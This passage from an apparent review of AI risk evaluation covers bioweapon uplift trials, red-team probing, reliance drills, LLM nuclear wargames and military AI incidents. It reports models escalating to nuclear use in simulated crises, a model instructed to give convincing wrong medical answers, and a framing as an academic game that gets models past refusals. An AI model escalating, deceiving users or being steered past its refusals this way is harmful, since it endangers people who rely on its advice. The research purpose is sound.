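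Participants with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and more of them started tasks. The exception was the final stage of the task that depended most on choosing exactly the right materials. The models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but they ordered the correct materials about as often as participants without it.

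Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI also came to think that it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, evidently because watching someone handle equipment taught them things that text did not.

### Why a good plan can still fail

The two 2026 biology studies are compatible, even though one found a large effect and the other found no significant difference in its main outcome. A multi-stage project succeeds only if every stage does, so a loss at one stage can cancel gains at others. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of two stages and a 20% chance of completing a third, which gives a 5% chance of finishing. If AI raises the first two chances to 70% but its mistakes lower the third to 10%, the novice gets further on average, but the chance of finishing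 is almost unchanged at 4.9%.

The virology trial in the Mythos Preview system card shows the same problem within a single written plan. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The protocols improved, but even the best one contained two critical failures.

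Comparing those averages also requires some caution. People who used Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people who used its successor, but Anthropic notes that they had four days for the task and the later groups had three. If an extra day can matter as much as a new model, comparisons between trials run under different conditions are unreliable. The group without AI, which did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, had only six people.

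A determined attacker with months to spare could test each stage, find out what went wrong and ask the model again. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by giving participants unlimited attempts, but few finished. The participants had less time than a real attacker would, but they also faced fewer obstacles, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and did not have to work in secret.

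### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Most uplift trials cover only biology. Gupta and colleagues tested how much an unreleased model helped people with planning for all four kinds of weapon. The goal in each scenario was to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear scenario, to acquire and smuggle material. They invited over 7,000 people and reported 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. Participants had some relevant education but no degree in the field, except in the nuclear scenario, which had no minimum education requirement. The researchers excluded experts to find out whether the model would create new attackers, so the study did not measure how much it would help people who already have the skills.

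They divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Crossover.** These people planned for a day with only internet search, then returned for a second day to revise their own plans with the model.
- **Control only.** They planned for one day with internet search and did not return.
- **Treatment only.** They planned with the model from the start, also for one day.

To measure help with creating a plan, the researchers compared the treatment-only group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. To measure help with revising one, they compared the crossover group's plans before and after the second day.

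The comparison for creating a plan is sound, but the one for revising lacks a control group that revised without AI. The crossover group had four extra hours as well as the model, and people usually improve a draft when they return to it, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the extra time.

Each plan went to at least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism, crime or security, and to further graders if the first graders disagreed strongly. The graders didn't know which plans had involved the model, and staff had removed phrases that would have revealed this. The experts rated accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chance that each stage and the whole attack would succeed.

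For uplift to count as material, at least one rating had to improve by 10% or more of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This had to hold for both creating and revising. Three further criteria covered whether the model's instruction reached expert level, whether it gave practical guidance, and whether the finished plans were likely enough to work. The practical-guidance criterion was met in every domain. The main results were as follows, with the required level for the last two columns in brackets:

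| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion. Experts rated the model's chemical instruction as highly as its radiological instruction, but the chemical plans showed no confirmed material uplift. Testers who assessed only the quality of the model's answers would have judged the two domains equally worrying.

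The radiological finding is less certain than the table suggests. The rule requires gains in both creating and revising plans, but the paper describes significant gains only in creating them. In at least one domain, the effects on creating and revising were both significant but went in opposite directions. The required chances of success come from records of past plots and differ greatly between domains. Three of 42 radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, so the requirement for delivery was just 7%, which the chemical plans would also have met. The casualty requirement of 2% is based on a single incident with 50 casualties. Because these requirements compare AI-assisted plans with past plots rather than with plans made without AI, exceeding them does not show that the model was the reason.

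The negative results are not very reliable either. An attacker who can get help creating a plan doesn't need help revising it, so a rule that requires both could dismiss a real danger. In the chemical domain, the researchers did find that the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans, such as avoiding detection. About 45 people used the model to create plans in each domain, so the trial could also have missed moderate effects.

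Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training data and updating its content filters before release. Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but give no figures for the retest. Most of the team worked for Amazon, so the company was largely judging its own product.

### How a trial can mislead

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. A study should measure the ability it is meant to measure, isolate the effect of the AI, specify which people and settings its results apply to, have enough data to support its conclusions, and report enough detail for others to check them. Most of the problems it lists also occur in medical trials, but some are specific to AI, such as control participants secretly using a chatbot or the model changing during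 the study.

Uplift looks smaller than it is when people who are supposed to work without AI secretly use it. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Even if all four had used it throughout, the measured effect would have shrunk by only about a twentieth. Others may have used AI without admitting it. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but argue that participants had little reason to cheat because they were paid hourly with no bonus. That pay arrangement also gave them less reason to try hard, so they poorly represent a committed attacker.

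Some trials lack a suitable control group. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training spent five hours planning a dangerous laboratory project. Ten used Beam, the company's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, another company's model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody worked without AI. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

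Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it measured only which model helped more. It was also too small to be reassuring, because even if none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. The company treats the score of 56 as an outlier that makes the average unreliable. That is statistically fair, but the best result matters more than the average for judging danger, because a single capable attacker could be enough to cause mass harm.

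Another problem is that participants may not use AI well. In the laboratory trial everyone had four hours of training, yet 40% of those with AI never showed the models a photograph of their work. Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often, so heavier use alone might not have helped, though better technique might have. For the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic paired five teams of biologists with experts in using language models and set them a defensive problem about crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of specialists. This suggests that trials with ordinary participants may understate what a model makes possible, although there were only five teams and none worked without AI.

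Developers replace the models tested in a long trial before its results appear. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about half a year after their trial ended, and two new models were added while it was running. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version so that everyone receives the same treatment. Adding new models is closer to what an attacker would do, but it makes the result harder to attribute to any one model.

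Researchers disagree more deeply about statistics. Under the guidelines, a claim of a new effect should have a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies because people and conditions vary too much, and they prefer detailed records of where participants succeed and fail. Both positions have merit, but a strict threshold reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss, and missing a real effect is the worse mistake when weapons are involved. The largest effect consistent with the data is more useful for a release decision. In the laboratory trial, that was an increase of about 2.6 times for a typical task, which few people would call negligible.

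Readers can judge this evidence only if developers publish enough detail. STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risks. According to Gupta and colleagues, none of the developer reports examined for STREAM met all its criteria. STREAM covers tests that involve only models and, as noted in the 2026 guidelines, leaves out randomised trials with human participants. Developers have therefore had no comparable standard for reporting the trials that measure uplift directly.

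### How trials affect the release of a model

Developers use these results, together with knowledge tests and expert probing, to decide which safeguards a model needs. The evidence is usually unclear, so how a company acts under uncertainty matters a great deal.

When results are unclear, Anthropic has tended to assume that a model could give novices dangerous help. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, so Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards. Under Amazon's framework, a model counts as providing uplift only if it exceeds every criterion, so an unclear result counts as no uplift. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", the label for models that add no material danger compared with similar ones that anyone can already download. A small and noisy trial could therefore lead to extra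 safeguards at one company and an unrestricted release at another.

Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the tools available in 2023, while Reflection AI compared Beam with a current rival. Comparing with a current rival is reasonable if the only question is what one more release adds, but it can miss small increases that accumulate. If each of ten successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the one before, no single increase would stand out, but the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

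Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one of them, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, but treats it as if it does. The model therefore has filters that block dangerous requests in real time, controls on who can bypass them, and protection against theft.

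The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the Mythos Preview system card, a model reached it if it could "significantly help" capable groups make such a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this definition under a literal reading, because they make people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September 2026, the test was whether a model could replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit. The new definition is more precise but harder to meet, so if a model is judged to be below the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell how much that result reflects the model's limits and how much it reflects the change in definition.

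The judgement has also become harder. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, partly because the model made mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch. Those mistakes would provide less protection if the model improved or users had better ways to check its answers.

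*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent ones. The company has little incentive to repeat a trial with novices because it already applies the CB-1 safeguards regardless of the result. Its policy allows it to skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, and the tests with human participants that it describes for Mythos 5.1 had no group working without AI. As a result, the most detailed public evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory with AI still concerns models from mid-2025.

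## Red-team exercises, staff drills and model-only simulations

Trials with human participants are slow, so most safety testing uses quicker methods. Experts try to provoke dangerous answers from models, employers can plant errors in their staff's everyday work, and researchers can simulate a crisis using only models.

### Expert probing

In a red-team exercise, a specialist might pose as a worried patient or a general under attack and keep rewording a question until the model gives dangerous advice. Because the specialist is trying to get such advice, a single success shows that the model can give it but not how often ordinary users would receive it. The exercise also doesn't show how often those users would act on it. If testers get dangerous advice in 30 of 200 conversations, that 15% rate depends on their skill as well as the model's faults.

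Reviewing a model's answers to typical questions gives a more useful rate of unsafe answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), which tested answers in Nepali, classed 0.32% of them as unsafe. At that rate, a million answers would include 3,200 unsafe ones. A review of answers alone can't show how often people would act on them, so the number of people at risk could be anywhere from 320, if they acted on 10% of the unsafe answers, to 2,880, if they acted on 90%.

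Experts may also notice problems that users miss. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and nearly alike. With only fifteen raters, the study is not conclusive, but it gives reason not to assume that patients would catch the errors doctors do.

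Research on deliberate attacks against AI models has largely ignored the people who use them. For *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched 9,275 papers on inputs designed to fool AI models and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with users. Their search began with an automatic filter, so it may have missed some. An enemy who tricks a model into reporting a missile that isn't there also needs an officer to believe the report, and this research rarely tests whether the officer would.

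### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test people in their actual jobs. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes its AI system's output worse to see whether staff follow it. Many companies already run a similar test by sending employees fake scam emails.

Their main example is a practice where doctors use AI to draft replies to patients. About once in every thousand emails, the system would add a small but medically important mistake. The software would flag any doctor who tried to send the email and stop it from going out. The procedure has five steps:

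1. **Choose the error.** It should not be too obvious, but it must be serious enough that the doctor would have done better without the AI.
2. **Assess the risk.** Investigators decide whether they can stop the drill before it hurts anyone, and whether staff may suspend it in an emergency.
3. **Run the drill.** Staff know that drills happen but not when.
4. **Check for side effects.** Investigators correct any harm, explain the drill to those involved and monitor morale.
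5. **Respond to failures.** A warning comes first, then training. If many people fail, the organisation changes its procedures or, in an extreme case, removes the AI.

Convincing errors for a drill are easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini hidden instructions to answer a medical exam question wrongly and as convincingly as possible. The model named the wrong heart condition and gave a plausible reason, although it usually gets that question right. But errors designed to convince may be harder to catch than accidental ones, so a drill that uses them could make staff look less careful than they are.

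The main advantage of a drill is that it can plant errors about as rarely as a good system makes them, so people are less likely to become suspicious than in most experiments, where errors are frequent. But rare errors also make data slow to collect. If one in 1,000 emails contained a planted error, a doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would see one about every 20 working days, or 11 times a year. Collecting 200 planted errors, enough to estimate the follow rate reasonably precisely, would take 18 doctors about a year.

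That is enough to judge a department but not an individual. If doctors typically miss 30% of planted errors, about two thirds of them will fail at least one of their first three drills. A failure also doesn't prove overreliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Some doctors would have made the same mistake without AI, and a drill has no control group to show how many.

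An employer should also count how often staff reject good drafts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends something similar for tests of how well people work with AI.

Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious, teach them to distrust good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. There is some evidence that being watched changes how people use AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers categorised images with AI recommendations. When a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, their reliance fell by 14%, from 30.5% to about 26%, and their answers became less accurate. The experiment did not involve drills, but drills also show employers how much their staff rely on AI.

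A field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua indirectly supports the idea that exposure to errors keeps people alert. According to Harvard's D3 institute, 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software job. Those whose AI was about 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was about 85% accurate, apparently because they were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically. The recruiters knew in advance how accurate their AI was, so the experiment did not test the effect of secret errors.

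No organisation appears to have published results from a reliance drill. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone and another would have AI advice. A third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors, and would learn straight after each error whether they had caught it. Comparing the groups would show whether the drill reduced overreliance and whether it also made students reject good advice, but not whether any effect lasted beyond the hour.

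For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues rule out drills during real operations because misleading an operator there is always too dangerous. The drills would have to take place in a training environment, where operators know that no mistake can start a war. Long exercises might add some realism by making people tired and bored, but operators would still know that the warnings weren't real.

### Models in the role of leaders

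Simulations without people avoid this danger, but they are easy to misread because a model playing a leader may act differently from how it would advise a leader to act, and the leader may not take its advice.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that tested five language models. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear actions made up at most about 0.2% of the choices made by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with about 7% for a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

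Those models are long obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. They thought governments were more likely to use models as advisers than to let them act alone, but warned that officials might come to approve the advice with so little thought that the model would in effect be deciding. Their simulation did not test this because it included no officials.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear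 attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

The 95% figure has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also uses it for a separate finding, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. Random accidents replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one at least once in 86% of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two cases. Accidents may also have contributed to the 95%.

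GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons one of the six times it led a country without a deadline, and all eight times it had one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the difference. Still, a tester who tried only the crises without deadlines would have thought the model far more restrained than it was in the crises with them.

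The models in these results were playing leaders in a game with winners and losers. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, so a model that escalated may have been following its assigned role. The same model might give a real leader milder advice. In the donation experiment described earlier, a chatbot gave away the whole prize when it made the decision itself but suggested much smaller gifts to users.

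### Models asked for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice by asking eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts on international relations. About half the scenarios concerned a crisis in which a nuclear-armed state could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked each version of a question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

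In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of the games it played as a leader in Payne's tournament, but recommended using them in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a long game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 rounds on average, and a 2% chance in each round would give about a 28% chance over a whole game. The rest of the gap could come from the role, the deadlines, the accidents or the scenarios, and neither study can separate their effects.

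The recommendations also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of the questions it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who already wants to escalate could therefore keep asking until the model agrees. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. However, a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

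Details that seem minor can change the advice. Models chose nuclear options in about 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. They also cite evidence that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the role of a state's strategic adviser after nine fixed rounds of escalation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine models answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Because this framing avoids the usual refusals, a study that uses it may overstate how often models would recommend a launch to an official who asked directly. But an official could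 use the same framing to avoid a refusal.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

If small changes to a question can make models more aggressive, other small changes should be able to make them less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version ten times and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

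Each country normally wrote down its private thoughts before choosing its actions. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten original runs to none. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48%. Providing a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

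Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that someone without technical skills can reduce escalation in such simulations. But they tested only one small model in one scenario. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so an adviser that always urged restraint would score well even if it failed to recommend a necessary defence.

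Instructions can also make a model's advice more escalatory. When Jensen and colleagues told the models that the state's survival was at risk and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. A frightened staff officer might well write similar instructions. The de-escalation instruction therefore protects people only as long as nobody removes or contradicts it. No one has tested whether the calmer advice it produces would lead officials to make calmer decisions.

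### Comparing model-only results with people

Some studies have run the same task with and without people, which lets us check whether models can stand in for human players. *Human vs. Machine* compared 214 national security experts, who played through a US–China crisis in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models asked to simulate how such teams would respond. The older GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine.

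Even those matches are loose, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points on a common action could still count as a match. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, and telling the models that every player was a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to their choices, so a planner could not have used these models to compare how a cautious cabinet and a reckless one would respond to the same advice.

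The medical trial by Bean and colleagues, described earlier, is a more direct test. The researchers repeated it with a language model that played the patient and consulted the chatbot in 300 conversations.

| Who gave the final answer | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient advised by the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
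| A person advised by the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients reproduced some of the loss of accuracy in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing what to do. They also varied far less than people did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their average scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get right, and did not predict this at all for naming conditions.

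Exam questions also failed to predict how well people would do with a model's help. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark on the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The models' accuracy when working alone didn't predict users' results either. GPT-4o alone chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8%, yet neither model's users did significantly better or worse than people without AI.

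The conversations show two reasons for this. People were hardly better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while people listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Small differences in what people typed could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

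The gap between models and their users could be smaller with newer models or trained staff. It could also protect people when the advice is bad, since those who overlook a correct suggestion may overlook a dangerous one too. The trial shows that model-only tests can be badly wrong about what people will do, but not that they always understate the danger.

### What tests without people can measure

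Model-only tests can nevertheless give a good estimate of how often a model gives rare bad advice, which human trials can't. Bean and colleagues took nearly eight weeks to collect 2,400 responses, including those from people without AI. If 0.32% of a chatbot's answers were unsafe, about eight in 2,400 would be. A set as large as Jensen and colleagues' would contain about 1,200 unsafe answers, enough to see which questions cause them. Researchers can also repeat such a test for every new model and include scenarios that would be too dangerous or distressing to try on people.

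These tests can provide *e*, the chance that the AI wrongly recommends an action, for the break-even calculation given earlier. The nuclear benchmark does not yet provide it, because its scenarios have no correct answers and a recommendation to threaten nuclear force is not necessarily a mistake. Testers could instead run thousands of variations on a false alarm like the one Petrov faced, where launching would be a mistake, and count how often a model recommends a launch.

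They could then show the model's worst real recommendations to officers and compare their decisions with those of officers who had no AI. People should also write some of the first-stage questions, because a model that makes few errors with a complete briefing may make many more when a tired officer leaves out half the facts.

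## Incidents and field trials in war, courts and clinics

Acting on wrong AI advice in a war or a hospital can cause far more harm than any experiment could allow. These incidents have no control group, so anyone studying one has to estimate what would probably have happened without the system. Field trials have control groups, but researchers can run them only where the worst outcome is much less severe than a war.

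### The Chinese ship

According to an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was wrong and had led US forces to prepare to intercept the ship. Their account relies on four anonymous sources, who did not all confirm the same details. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages that show who confirmed what.

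| Claim or question | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | All four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | Unclear |
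| What made officials look again | Not reported |

Some later accounts leave out these distinctions. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), for example, attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The military has not given its own version. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

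Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of how the analyst used AI. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the military's format for intelligence reports. These accounts do not include the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot may have invented the cargo, misread an ambiguous entry, or offered a guess that the analyst reported as fact.

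Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That probably describes the analyst, who seems to have accepted a wrong answer without checking it, but it may not describe the officers who read the report. The report looked like any other intelligence product, so they may have thought they were trusting a colleague's work and not known that AI was involved. A disclaimer on a chatbot's answer doesn't help someone who reads only the finished report. Most of the experiments described earlier told participants that the advice came from AI, so testing this situation would require researchers to plant AI errors in documents that appear to be a colleague's work.

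An analyst working without AI might also have misread the manifest, but would have known which source supported each statement. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their data were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. The AI probably made the false report more likely, though a single case cannot show by how much.

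Officials found the error when they examined the intelligence behind the report. If they routinely do this before any boarding, the military was not as close to a mistake as the timing suggests. But if they did it only because one officer was suspicious, luck played a large part. Boarding the ship also might not have started a war, since it could have ended with a fruitless search and a diplomatic protest.

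### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

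The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, says the wall between the school and the base dates from 2015 and the school's separate entrances from 2015 or 2016. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. According to Just Security, officers reportedly used the outdated data to create coordinates for the strike without checking them against current images.

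The role of the Maven Smart System is disputed. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. US officials said it helped select both targets and weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Washington Post found that Maven had suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that it recommended the school site. But a former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably already on a target list, because the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have taken an old human error from the database and presented it as a current recommendation.

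The reports also differ on whether the software gave warnings. KEYT, a local television station that carries CNN's reports, recounts that, according to CNN's sources, the software used to develop targets displayed alerts that some of the intelligence was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and approved the strikes, according to the same account. A Bloomberg investigation, relayed in Erfan's partisan newsletter (*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026), found that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

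These are opposite failures. If commanders bypassed the alerts, they rejected a correct warning, though apparently out of haste rather than distrust. If staff assumed that Maven would catch old data, they made an omission error by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong. Both failures may have occurred, since the commanders and staff may have been looking at different information.

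Other checks were also weak. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the site. The military's target vetting process, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it in this case.

The outdated entry would have been in the database even without Maven. In 1999, long before such systems, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had relied on maps and databases that did not show where the embassy was. But Maven let US forces strike much faster. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

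Speed can increase harm even if the AI adds no errors of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date. In a slow campaign, officers strike 200 targets and their reviews catch 90% of the outdated entries, so the expected number of mistaken strikes is 0.2. In a fast one, they strike 1,000 targets and catch only half, so the expected number is 5. The expected number of mistaken strikes rises 25-fold because there are more targets and each gets a less careful review. An experiment that measures only how often officers follow wrong recommendations would miss the effect of the larger number of targets.

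After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags problems that human reviewers missed. Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These changes could have prevented the strike if it happened because Maven raised no alert, but would have made less difference if commanders were already ignoring alerts. Staff may also check less themselves if they expect the software to do it.

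### A detection near Barisha

The AI's effect is clearer in an earlier strike involving Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that preceded the Maven Smart System. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

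If Shabibi's account is right, the strike would probably not have happened without the software, because nobody had noticed the vehicle. The software was correct that there was a vehicle, so this would have counted as a success in a test of whether it can find vehicles. If the men were civilians, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat.

### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

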